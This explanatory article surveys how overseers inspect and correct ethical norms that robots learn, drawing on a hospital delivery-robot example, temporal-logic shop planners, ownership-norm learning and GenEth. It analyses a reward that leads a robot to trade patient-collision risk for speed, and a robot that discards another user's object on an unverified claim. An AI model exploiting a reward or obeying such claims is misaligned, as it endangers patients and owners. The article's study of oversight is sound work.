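# Human interfaces for checking and correcting what a learning robot has learned about ethics

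## What a robot can learn about right conduct

A learning robot gets at least some of its behaviour from data, which can come from recordings of people doing a task, corrections from people who watch it work, or its own attempts. Engineers use learning because nobody can write down in advance what a robot should do in every corridor, kitchen or street. This data also contains information about how to treat nearby people and their belongings, so along with the task, a robot can learn ways of treating people that nobody chose.

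An overseer is a person with the authority and the means to inspect or change a robot's learned behaviour. Overseers work through interfaces such as a conversation with the robot, a screen that lists its rules, or a procedure for releasing new software. The subject overlaps with machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people and other machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 systems from that field and starts from a division that dates to 2005. In top-down systems, the designers begin with an ethical theory or a list of rules; in bottom-up systems, the machine learns from data; and hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

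Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines and meal trays between wards. Its makers trained it on recordings of nurses and porters steering it by remote control over some weeks. The staff were in a hurry, so they took the shortest line down each corridor, even when it passed thirty centimetres from a patient using a walking frame. The robot now takes the same line when nobody is steering.

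### Demonstration, reward and correction

Those recordings gave the robot a policy, a learned mapping from what it senses to what it does. The simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which engineers collect pairs of situation and action and fit a model that reproduces the action when given the situation. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. In the hospital, this means haste is treated as skill. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that demonstrations contain a good deal that is irrelevant to the task, and that the choice of demonstrator matters a lot for the result. The recordings do not distinguish the thirty centimetres, which was an accident of a busy shift, from the left turn at the lift, which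 was part of the job.

Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and the robot learns by trial and error to maximise its score. Gammelli and colleagues note that rewards are hard to design and that a learner can exploit them in ways the designer did not want. Inverse reinforcement learning combines the two methods by having the learner infer a reward function from demonstrations. A learner that watched the hurried porters would probably infer that saving seconds is very important and that giving patients space matters very little.

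A current system shows how this can happen with a perfectly sensible formula. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their reward at time step *t* of an attempt that ends at step *T* is:

- 0 if *t* = *T* and the attempt succeeded
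- −*C* if *t* = *T* and the attempt failed, where *C* is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

A successful attempt's score is the negative of its length, so faster successes score higher. This is fine for folding shirts, and on some of the hardest tasks the full training method more than doubled the number of successes per hour.

Under the same formula, suppose the hospital robot takes 600 steps by the wide route past the patient and 560 by the close one. If the tray arrives either way, the scores are −600 and −560, so training favours the close route. Suppose also that the robot touches the patient or the frame on one close pass in fifty, and that a human labels those deliveries as failures. The close route then averages −560 − *C*/50, which still beats −600 unless *C* is greater than 2,000, and that threshold rises as contact becomes rarer. A designer who set *C* at 1,000 would unintentionally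 have made hitting a patient count the same as 1,000 extra steps, which is too little for training to favour the wide route.

The last way a robot can learn right conduct is from corrections. While the robot works, a person takes over the controls to steer it out of trouble, and the recording is added to the next round of training. Amin and colleagues treat every action the person takes during a correction as good, which they call reasonable if human experts always correct well. They acknowledge that experts do not always do so, that taking over disrupts the task, and that it fixes large mistakes better than subtle ones. A porter who grabs the controls just before a collision may well teach a hospital robot not to collide. But he will probably do nothing when it passes thirty centimetres from a patient, because he walks that close to patients himself.

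### How a good record hides a rare fault

Suppose the hospital robot completes 99% of its deliveries. On one delivery in 200, it meets a patient using a walking frame in a narrow stretch, and it passes too close every time. The delivery log will not show this, because it records a success when the tray arrives.

Someone watching the robot can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in a share *p* of deliveries, the chance that *n* randomly chosen deliveries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1/200, an observer who follows the robot for 100 deliveries has a 61% chance of never seeing the fault. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 600 deliveries. Both figures assume the observer is looking at the patient when the fault occurs.

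Harm is rarer still. If one close pass in fifty ends in contact, contact occurs once in 10,000 deliveries and lowers the success rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. At 50 deliveries a day each, one robot would average one contact about every 200 days, and forty robots running the same policy would average one about every five days.

A success rate captures only the faults that someone has written into the definition of success. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues deliberately counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar faced up, to see whether training could stop the robot from leaving it face down. This is a good method, but it only works for faults that someone has already noticed.

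### Competence with norms

A robot that copies behaviour cannot tell a norm from a habit. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Hospital staff pass close to patients but don't demand this of each other, so the close pass that the robot has learned is a habit by this definition. Eating ice cream at the beach is also a habit, but standing in line for it is a norm because people demand it of each other.

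Malle and colleagues derive six requirements for a robot that is competent with norms:

- It distinguishes prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions, and each of them acts differently on its plans: a prescription sets a goal, a prohibition stops one.
- It recognises what context it is in. When the researchers asked people to state the norms for everyday scenes, 95% of the answers applied to one scene only.
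- It estimates how many people in the community actually comply.
- It represents how strongly the community demands compliance, on a scale where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed.
- When norms conflict, it uses those strengths to choose the least costly violation.
- It organises its norms, perhaps as a network with the strong and widely shared ones at the centre.

The hospital robot meets none of these conditions. When it is delivering a late tray and a slow patient is ahead of it, a nurse would recognise a conflict between punctuality and care. The robot represents neither, so it has no conflict to resolve.

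More observation would not fix this, because there is usually nothing to see when people comply with a prohibition. A thousand hours of corridor video contain no distinct event called "not crowding a patient". Disapproval would be informative, but it is scarce where people behave well, and people rarely praise ordinary decency. Malle made a related point in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015): children learn some norms by noticing regularities and how sharply others react to a breach, but they need somebody to teach them the rest.

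For an overseer, the most important claim in the 2019 paper is that robots which learn only from behaviour or sanctions "cannot express what they have learned". Such a robot can only rank an action as best in its context, whereas a person can check a norm that the robot can state. The claim applies to the common methods rather than to all learning, since Malle and colleagues also mention algorithms that learn explicit norms from observed behaviour. They recommend a hybrid in which designers build in a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the robot updates it through instruction, observation and requests for advice. The details rest partly on what they call preliminary research, and a robot could surely be useful with less than all of this.

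### Five places where a norm can sit

Whether a person can read what a robot has learned depends mostly on where the system stores it. The norm "keep a metre away from anyone on a walking frame" serves as an example for each of the five places in turn.

A robot's lesson about right conduct can take the form of an explicit rule, written as a line in a program or a logical formula, such as "if a person with a walking frame is within three metres, keep at least one metre away." Anyone with a little training can read the rule, but reading it doesn't show whether the robot's cameras will recognise a walking frame.

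A principle for weighing duties is more general. The system grades each available action by how far it satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and delivering on time, and the principle determines which combination of grades wins. For example, it might select the action that protects the patient better by one grade, unless that action delays the delivery by three grades. A person can also read and dispute this principle, but the grades need to be checked separately, because even a sound principle will allow the robot to pass someone at a distance of thirty centimetres if the system grades that as harmless.

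Reward weights and features are numbers. A feature measures a property of the situation, such as distance to a person, and its weight sets how much that property counts. Suppose the robot loses one point for each second of travel and *w* points for each metre that its gap from a person falls short of one metre. Going wide adds four seconds and so loses four points, while passing at thirty centimetres loses 0.7*w*. With *w* = 10 that is seven points, and the robot goes wide; with *w* = 5 it is 3.5 points, and the robot squeezes past. So a person can easily read the weight and still not see what conduct follows from it. And if no feature registers walking frames, no choice of weights can make the robot give extra room to the people who use them.

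Designers can also write the norm as ordinary text, which a language model uses to choose or vet the robot's actions. This is the most readable form, since a ward sister could check it without help. But the text does not determine how the model will apply it in a particular corridor at a particular moment.

Behaviour cloning stores everything the robot learns in the weights of a neural network. The model that Amin and colleagues trained builds on a vision-and-language network of four billion weights, with 860 million more for producing movements, and none of them is labelled "distance to patients". The model also generates a short text naming its next sub-task, such as picking up a coffee cup. From this an observer can learn what the robot is about to do, but not how closely it will pass someone on the way. Researchers can recover parts of what such a network encodes, but a person cannot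 read it directly from the weights.

Many robots combine several of these forms, and then it matters which one controls the robot's movements. Machine-ethics research has favoured the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that change the reward to obtain ethical behaviour and eight that change the policy. Much of that evidence comes from small simulated worlds, including a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong. A reward function is often used only during training. An overseer who reads it afterwards learns what the designers were aiming for, but the trained policy may not match that aim.

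### What an overseer needs to do

Most robots that work near people have an emergency stop. If a robot passes too close to a patient with a walking frame in a corridor, stopping it might prevent a fall. But after the restart the robot runs the same policy and will pass the next walking frame at the same distance. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that new observations can change a robot's next action without changing its model's parameters. Pressing the stop button or steering with a joystick changes the robot's later behaviour only if somebody feeds the episode back into training.

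To change what the robot has learned, an overseer needs four other operations. One is inspection, which means finding out what the robot has learned by reading the stored form, asking the robot, or testing it.

Testing with what-if questions works even when the overseer can't read what the robot has learned. The overseer describes or stages a situation, such as a patient with a walking frame standing in the narrow stretch by the lift, and sees what the robot would do. This can be staged in a simulator or with a colleague using a borrowed frame. One staged run reveals the fault that took about 600 random deliveries to find. But the overseer has to think of testing with walking frames, and a robot that has learned one odd thing from hurried staff may have learned others that nobody thinks to ask about.

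A correction is a change a person makes to alter the robot's future behaviour. Correcting an explicit rule can be as simple as editing a distance. Correcting a neural network usually means collecting new examples and training new weights, which may also change behaviour that was fine before. For example, a robot retrained to stay a metre away from walking frames might stop in a narrow corridor and block a bed coming the other way. Gao and colleagues therefore treat new weights as candidates that need validation before release, and they make activation on any particular robot a separate step.

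Rollback returns a robot to an earlier version of its software or policy. It is the fastest remedy when an update has made things worse, provided that somebody kept the earlier version and knows how it behaved. It would not fix the close pass at the hospital, which came from the original demonstrations and is present in every earlier version. Even when an earlier version lacks the fault, retraining on the same data can bring it back. Amin and colleagues retrain on everything they have collected for a task so far, and a hospital that did the same after a rollback would also have to remove the recordings that caused the fault. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can also keep records and skills in a memory outside its weights, so restoring only the weights may leave part of the learning in place.

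## Asking a robot about its rules and changing them by conversation

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues at Tufts University describe a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions in advance. A user can ask about the robot's explicit rules, or norms, and change them in ordinary English conversation.

In one example, a simulated robot goes shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one of them. The robot can pick up items, put them down, buy them, and leave the store with or without paying. Its two norms are to bring back everything the user wants and not to steal.

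### One shop rule in temporal logic

The planner needs these norms in a form it can compute with. Kasenberg and colleagues use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of them matter here:

- G, "always", means that a statement holds now and at every later step.
- F, "eventually", means that a statement holds now or at some later step.

Prohibitions usually become "always" norms, and goals become "eventually" norms. A robot permanently breaks "never steal" the first time it steals, and a user can find that step in a log. A goal such as "bring back the watch" is broken only if the trip ends without the watch, so nobody can say the robot has broken it before then.

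To translate the norm against stealing, someone first has to spell out what theft is, because the robot has only a few facts that it can check at each step. It can check whether it is leaving, whether it is holding item *o*, and whether it has bought *o*. Theft is the combination of leaving, holding *o* and not having bought *o*. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", that is leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*). A ¬ in front of the whole expression forbids the combination, and a G in front of that forbids it at every step. Finally, ⟨*o*⟩ makes the planner count each stolen item as a separate violation. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, a companion paper, write the finished norm as:

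⟨*o*⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

The shopping goal is ⟨*o*⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(*o*)), which costs one violation for each item the robot leaves behind.

The robot can't satisfy both norms, so the planner compares the violations in each possible plan:

| Plan | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
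| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch, take the glasses without paying | 1 | 0 |
| Take both without paying | 2 | 0 |

Each norm has a priority and a weight. When norms have the same priority, the planner uses their weights to trade violations of one against violations of another. It never breaks a higher-priority norm to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are. The norm against stealing has the higher priority, so the planner minimises thefts first and then items left behind. Two plans tie for best, and the robot buys the glasses.

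If both norms had the same priority and the same weight, a plan to buy the watch and steal the glasses would involve one violation, the same number as the honest plans. The reward formula for the hospital robot had a similar weakness, since enough saved steps could outweigh an occasional collision. If a norm against collisions had a higher priority, no number of saved steps could outweigh one.

### Questions and counterfactual plans

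When the user asks "What rules do you follow?", the robot lists both norms in English. It can also list what it did and which norms it broke, in this case by leaving without the watch. A fixed procedure turns each formula into a sentence by making an action the main verb and attaching the other facts in "which" and "while" clauses. The planner obeys the same formulas, so the list matches the norms that control the robot. But the list doesn't show which norm has priority, so the user has to ask further questions to find out.

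"Why" questions bring it out. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, set out how the system answers them:

1. It checks the premise. If the user asks "Why didn't you buy anything?", the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. To "Why didn't you buy everything?", the robot replies that this was impossible.
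3. If there was an alternative, the system adds the opposite of the premise as a temporary norm above all the others, and plans again. This produces the least bad plan in which the premise is false.
4. It compares the violations in that counterfactual plan with the violations in what the robot did.

Suppose the user asks why the robot didn't leave the store with everything. The best counterfactual plan is to pick up the glasses and the watch, buy only the watch and walk out. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, but this would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have left with everything, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. The last answer shows that the robot ranks leaving with unpaid glasses as worse than leaving without the watch.

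When asked "Why did you buy the glasses?", the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and its counterfactual plan is to buy the watch. This answer is useful to an overseer because it shows that the norms don't determine which item to buy. A user who needs the glasses more than the watch now has a reason to add a norm, even though the robot happened to make the right choice this time.

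The "impossible" reply is less helpful because the robot never mentions that it was short of money. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the system doesn't look for the cause.

### Trying an edit before adopting it

A user adds a norm with phrases such as "you must" or "you can't". After "You must not leave the store", the robot replies "Okay" and lists three norms instead of two. It also judges its past behaviour by the new list, so it reports that it broke a rule by leaving. Saying "You may leave the store" removes the norm, and "you don't have to" removes a norm that requires something.

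None of these replies shows what the robot will do next. For example, a robot with "You must not leave the store" at the top of its list would never come home, but the user couldn't tell this from the reply "Okay."

The word "suppose" does let the user preview a rule change. In one example, the user tells the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave the store while holding everything. The robot replies that its only remaining norm would be the one against stealing. When the user asks what it would have done, the robot says it would have left the store. It would have bought nothing and broken no rules.

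Kasenberg and colleagues use this exchange to demonstrate the feature, but it also shows why a preview of the plan matters. Somebody who says "you don't have to bring everything" probably means that one item will do, but in this system, saying it deletes the robot's only reason to shop. The shorter list of rules looks harmless, and the mistake is obvious only in the plan.

If the user likes the result, the command "make it so" turns the hypothetical change into a real one. It changes only the robot's norms and leaves the record of what the robot actually did intact. The command adopts exactly the change the user has just tried, so the user doesn't have to restate it and risk getting it wrong.

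A preview like this would have helped with the retrained hospital robot that kept a metre away from walking frames and then blocked a bed in a narrow corridor. An overseer could have asked what it would do under the new norm before any patient met it. However, "suppose" replays only one trip through one shop. The overseer would have seen the blocked bed only by trying the norm in a corridor with a bed in it, so an important edit needs to be tried in a set of test situations.

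### Where the conversation breaks down

The system accepts only a small part of temporal logic. Each norm can have one "always" or one "eventually", applied to a list of facts joined by "and", and each fact can concern at most one object. "Never be close to anyone who is using a walking frame" fits. Three other reasonable hospital norms don't:

- "Wait until the patient has passed" needs an operator for "until".
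- "Whenever a patient asks for help, fetch a nurse" needs an "eventually" inside an "always".
- "Never give a patient someone else's medicine" needs a fact that relates two things, the medicine and the patient.

A language model could probably accept much looser English than the system's parser does, but it could also produce the wrong formula from a clear sentence. So the user would need to see the formula translated back into fixed English before adopting it.

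The newest norm always takes priority over older ones, so a user can't undo the removal of a norm just by stating it again. Suppose the user removes the norm about bringing everything back, then restates it in the same words. The robot has the same two norms as before, but the restated norm is now the newest and outranks the norm against stealing, so the best plan is to buy one item and steal the other. Undoing the edit would require restoring the priorities as well as the words. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could show what it would do with the new norm at different priorities and ask which the user prefers.

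To remove a norm, the user has to specify it exactly. "You can go home now" would not cancel "You must not leave the store", although a shop assistant would understand that it did. Exceptions cause the same problem. If the shop gives away leaflets, permission to leave with one matches no existing norm, because the norm against stealing covers every item. Kasenberg and colleagues propose approximate matching and clarifying questions, and raise the possibility of letting only trusted users remove norms.

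The planner is the largest obstacle to using this on a real robot. Kasenberg and colleagues' poster for the 2020 paper describes it as "impractical for nontrivial domains". The planner needs a complete model of how its actions change the world, which would be hard to provide for a hospital corridor. It can plan when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, but the method for answering "why" questions works only when the outcome of every action is certain. The planner also scales badly as norms are added. Each norm comes with a small state machine that tracks whether the robot has met or broken it, and the planner has to consider every combination of those states. If each machine has two states, twenty norms can multiply the number of situations by about a million.

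### What people made of the explanations

For the companion paper on justifications, Kasenberg and colleagues tested the robot's answers on 89 people recruited online. Each person read five transcripts and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it makes decisions, and trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. Some transcripts had the system's real answers. Others had vague answers that mentioned "more important rules" without describing the alternative, or full answers in clumsy English that copied the formulas almost word for word.

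People rated the real answers higher than both alternatives on the two statements about understanding. They also trusted the robot with the real answers more than the one with clumsy English (p = .004). The increase in trust over the vague answers was not significant (p = .060), so the paper overstates its results in concluding that the study confirmed its hypothesis about trust.

For oversight, the bigger problem is that the study measured people's sense of understanding the robot, and people can feel they understand a robot and still be wrong about what it will do. Participants didn't have to predict the robot's next move or find or repair a bad norm, and the transcripts didn't include adding norms, removing them or using "suppose". The 2020 paper also cautions that the comparison mainly tested the wording, so it should not count as support for the algorithm that constructs the explanations.

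More recent work still uses the counterfactual method and has the same problem of scale. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies the method to a program that schedules nurses' shifts under twenty written policies. The user picks a question from a template, such as why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday 3 February off. The program then forbids that day off, draws up a new schedule and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. In Zelda's case, the new schedule breaks the policy on her preferred day off.

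For another nurse, Howard, the search could not finish. The program stops such a search after five seconds and uses the last schedule it found. Its explanation still includes the words "all possible schedules would violate policies", though a search that stopped early cannot establish this. It also includes a note that other schedules might violate different policies. Of the 12 people who read both explanations, nine said each one made sense straight away, and five wanted more information about Howard's.

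The policy language that Merhout and Inclezan use handles exceptions by letting one rule override another that "normally" holds. The program, however, relies on penalties rather than priorities. Leaving a shift one nurse short adds six penalty points, and breaking a nurse's preference adds three. A scheduler that minimises the total would leave the shift short to avoid breaking three preferences. The hospital might not want that, but anyone can find the problem by reading the penalties.

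### Learning norms from reprimands

In all these systems, somebody stated the norms, but Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built one that infers norms about property from people's corrections. It stores general norms, permissions for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. The norms are short and readable. For instance, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. The robot treats an action as allowed unless a rule or permission forbids it.

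In a video demonstration, a Baxter robot is about to throw away a red object when a user called Xuan says "No Baxter, that's mine!" From this, the system learns that Xuan owns the object and that the robot must not throw it away because it belongs to Xuan. The robot then finishes clearing the table without touching the other red objects, which it predicts are also Xuan's.

People often forbid or allow an action on a single object without giving a reason. When someone forbids an action, the system starts with a rule that forbids it on every object, then looks for conditions that exclude the objects people have allowed. When someone allows an action on an object, the system adds an exception to any rule that wrongly covered that object.

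A correction can also change the system's estimate of who owns an object. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that Alexis owns a mug and, in poor light, a 50% chance that the mug is red. It has one rule against throwing away owned things and another against throwing away red things. The chance that at least one rule applies is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. If someone forbids throwing the mug away, Bayes' rule raises the chance that Alexis owns it to 0.30/0.65, or about 46%. Without the rule about red things, the same correction would have raised it to 100%.

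A reprimand can change either the robot's rules or its beliefs about who owns what. As a rule of thumb, the system looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules. The person giving the reprimand can't tell at the time which has changed, but can check by reading the rules and the ownership probabilities afterwards.

Tan and colleagues measured performance in simulation, with twenty blocks, three possible owners and three norms to learn. When the system had permissions for every block and ownership was certain, its rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, they predicted 76% correctly, compared with 58% for a robot that assumes everything is allowed.

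Tan and colleagues read the learned rules and found that those from the poorer conditions often differed considerably in meaning from the real norms, which the success rate alone would not have shown. A robot with 76% accuracy might have the right rule but be unsure who owns the blocks, or it might have learned a rule about colour that happens to fit most of the blocks. Because the rules are readable, a person can tell these cases apart and state the correct rule.

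The system also needed a fair amount of correction. When Tan and colleagues told it to throw away all twenty blocks except where a norm forbade it, it made 6.3 mistakes on average before it finished. A robot that learned nothing would have made 15. Six corrections are acceptable when the objects are toy blocks, but they would be harder to accept if each mistake threw away someone's photograph.

The real robot appears only in the video, which also shows a weakness. When a second user, Jake, asks the robot to throw away an object it believes is Xuan's, it refuses. But when Jake then claims that the object is his alone, the robot throws it away.

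Readable norms can also come from demonstrations. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given state, and then force the learner to take the obligatory ones. If the hurried porters were the experts, the close pass could well end up on the list of permitted actions. An overseer would be more likely to find it there than in a neural network's weights.

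### Teaching a community's norms

A single user's reprimands show what that user objects to, which may not be what the community expects. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Brown University project in which researchers begin by asking many people what the norms are. In the first study, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library and a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common norms of each kind for each of eight scenes. They found that 87.5% of the prescriptions belonged to only one scene, compared with 46% of the prohibitions.

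In a second study, 100 people judged whether a given norm applied to a scene. They almost unanimously recognised the prescriptions that belonged there, but were slower and less consistent with prohibitions. This is a problem for robot safety because many of the norms that protect people are prohibitions, such as not crowding a patient. Robots can rarely learn prohibitions by observation, and these results suggest people won't readily volunteer them either, so an interface probably has to prompt people for them explicitly.

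The answers become a starting set of norms, which Malle and colleagues picture as a cube. One side lists contexts, another lists actions, and the third gives the force of the norm, from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. An overseer could look up "patient's room" and find every norm that applies there. Efficiency would also be a norm in the cube. If it were set at 0.3 and "keep clear of patients" at 0.8, an overseer could see that the hospital robot should deliver a tray late rather than squeeze past a patient using a walking frame.

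People then refine the set of norms in what the researchers call the Norm Learning Game. The robot proposes a plan in text or virtual reality, and a person corrects it before the robot acts in the real world. The person can point out that the robot has misidentified the context, add a missing norm, or change a norm's force. Distinguishing these corrections is useful because a robot that fails to recognise a patient's room needs a different repair from one that has no norm about patients' rooms. The researchers also want the robot to report inconsistencies between its teachers so that a hospital could settle them. Malle and colleagues had not fully tested the method when they published it.

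A later algorithm from the same group shows how easily this readability can be lost. People tend to teach robots in two ways, by telling them what to do and by rating what they did. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, 89.5% of people teaching a simulated robot in a healthcare setting used both. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines the two in one algorithm. An instruction makes the named action more likely, and a rating makes the robot's last action more or less likely, depending on the score.

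They tested it with simulated teachers on a grid of five by ten coloured squares, where the robot had to reach a goal and avoid prohibited colours. A mixture of 70% instructions and 30% ratings seemed to give the best compromise between reaching the goal and obeying the norms. Rating actions by their long-term consequences worked badly, and its effect depended on how much weight the robot gave to distant rewards, a setting the teacher couldn't see. Robots that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but broke many norms, while those that gave them little weight broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal.

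This robot stores what it has learned as five reward values, one for each colour. An overseer can read all five in a few seconds, but can't tell from a low value for red whether red marks a prohibited room or a slow route. The overseer also has to run the planner to find out how the robot will weigh avoiding red against reaching the goal.

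## An eldercare robot whose principle is learned from cases

The shopping robot needed somebody to state its rules and put them in order. Most people would struggle to do this for a robot in a care home, though they could probably say what it should do in a particular case. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth, a program that learns from such judgments. Ethicists say which of two actions is better in each of a series of cases, and GenEth works out a principle that agrees with all their answers.

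The idea comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless another duty overrides it. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, note that defenders of this view never supplied a procedure for deciding which duty takes precedence, but held that the answer is obvious in particular cases. GenEth learns a principle using those answers as training data, and a robot then uses the principle to choose its actions. Anderson and Anderson call this case-supported principle-based behaviour.

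### From judgements to clauses

Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take a medicine and the patient refuses. The robot can notify a member of staff or leave the patient alone. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, an early paper on the program, enter three cases of this dilemma:

- **Case A:** Missing the dose would harm the patient. Notifying is better.
- **Case B:** The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable. Not notifying is better.
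- **Case C:** The medicine would bring a considerable benefit, such as ending debilitating symptoms. Notifying is better.

For each case, the user names the ethically relevant features and says how strongly each one is present. The program infers the duties from these. In case A, harm is present in the worse action, so the program infers a duty to minimise harm and asks the user to confirm it.

Case B shows why the confirmation is needed. The better action there gives up a benefit, so the program proposed a duty to minimise benefit. The user rejected this, and the program switched to a duty to maximise benefit. The better action then did worse on the only duty in the case, so the program prompted the user to say what else was at stake. The user answered that leaving the patient alone respects the patient's autonomy.

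Each action then gets a value for each duty: +1 if it satisfies the duty, −1 if it violates it, and 0 if the duty isn't involved. In case A, notifying scores +1 on minimising harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, and leaving the patient alone scores the reverse. The program stores only the better action's values minus the worse action's. Case A is (2, 0, −2) and case B is (0, −2, 2), in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. A positive number for harm means the better action prevents more harm. The program also reverses the signs of each case to produce a mirror image, which the principle has to reject.

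The principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference in every duty. With Δ*d*ᵢ for the difference in duty *i*, *v* for the bounds, and ∨ for "or", action *a*₁ is preferable to action *a*₂ if:

(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ)

An action needs to satisfy only one clause. To find the clauses, the program uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples and counterexamples:

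1. It starts with one clause whose bounds are all at their lowest possible values, so the clause accepts every case and every mirror image.
2. It raises the bounds until the clause rejects all the mirror images.
3. If the clause now also rejects a real case, the program adds another clause and raises its bounds in the same way, until that clause accepts at least one of the remaining real cases and no mirror images.
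4. It repeats this until the clauses together accept every real case.

The method produces the least specific principle it can find that fits all the cases, so the principle also applies to cases nobody has entered. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) gives two reasons for choosing this method. It works with few examples, which suits a field where agreed cases are scarce, and it can represent relationships between duties that a weighted sum cannot.

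From cases A and B, the program produces this principle:

- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

In this dilemma, that means the robot notifies staff when doing so prevents harm, and otherwise respects the patient's refusal.

### What one new case changes

When the user entered case C, its values were the same as in case B, but the answer was the opposite. GenEth treats this as a contradiction, since two cases that are alike in every relevant way can't have different right answers. The user can change one of the judgements, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale of an existing feature. Here the user widened the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2, so case C became (0, 4, −2). The program then produced a new principle:

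- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

The table shows the results of applying the old and new principles to the three cases and two further situations. Each difference is the value for notifying minus the value for not notifying.

| Situation | Harm, benefit, autonomy | Before case C | After case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the medicine prevents harm | 2, 0, −2 | Notify | Notify |
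| B: small benefit | 0, 2, −2 | Don't notify | Don't notify |
| C: considerable benefit | 0, 4, −2 | Don't notify | Notify |
| Benefit between B and C | 0, 3, −2 | Don't notify | Tie |
| Considerable benefit, but notifying harms the patient | −2, 4, −2 | Don't notify | Tie |

A tie means that each action satisfies a clause when compared with the other, and the robot may do either. The tie in the fourth row is reasonable because the benefit is halfway between those in two cases with opposite answers.

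The tie in the last row is more worrying. Suppose reporting this patient would set off a panic attack. The old principle protected the patient from that, but the new clause about benefit sets no limit on harm. The user who entered case C never said that a large benefit could justify harm. The clause has no limit because the program keeps each clause as general as the cases allow, and no case required one.

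The same gap appears in a principle for assisted driving that Anderson and Anderson derived from six cases. One of its five clauses favours whichever action better keeps the car in its lane, whatever the harm. If a driver swerved out of the lane to avoid a person, and the automatic control would steer the car back towards that person, the principle would rate taking control and leaving the driver alone as equal. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything, and they call the principle's judgements on untested cases provisional.

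An overseer can find these gaps by reading the clauses and repair them by adding another case. If the user entered the panic attack with "don't notify" as the answer, the program would have to add Δharm ≥ −1 to the clause about benefit. But somebody has to notice the gap first. Running a set of test situations before and after adding each new case would be wise, as with the "suppose" command in the shopping example.

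Some corrections take more work. In a fourth case, the medicine again offers a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond at all, and the right answer is to notify. This contradicted case B. The user resolved the contradiction by adding a duty to maximise interaction, and also had to supply values for that duty in the earlier case. So to make a correction in GenEth, an ethicist has to give a verdict and also work out why the new case differs from the old ones.

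Undoing a correction is easier. The user can edit or delete cases, and can save a dilemma and restore it later. The set of features and their scales shrink to fit the remaining cases, so deleting case C should also remove its effects. In the shopping robot, by contrast, restating a deleted rule gave it a different priority.

### How the robot ranks its actions

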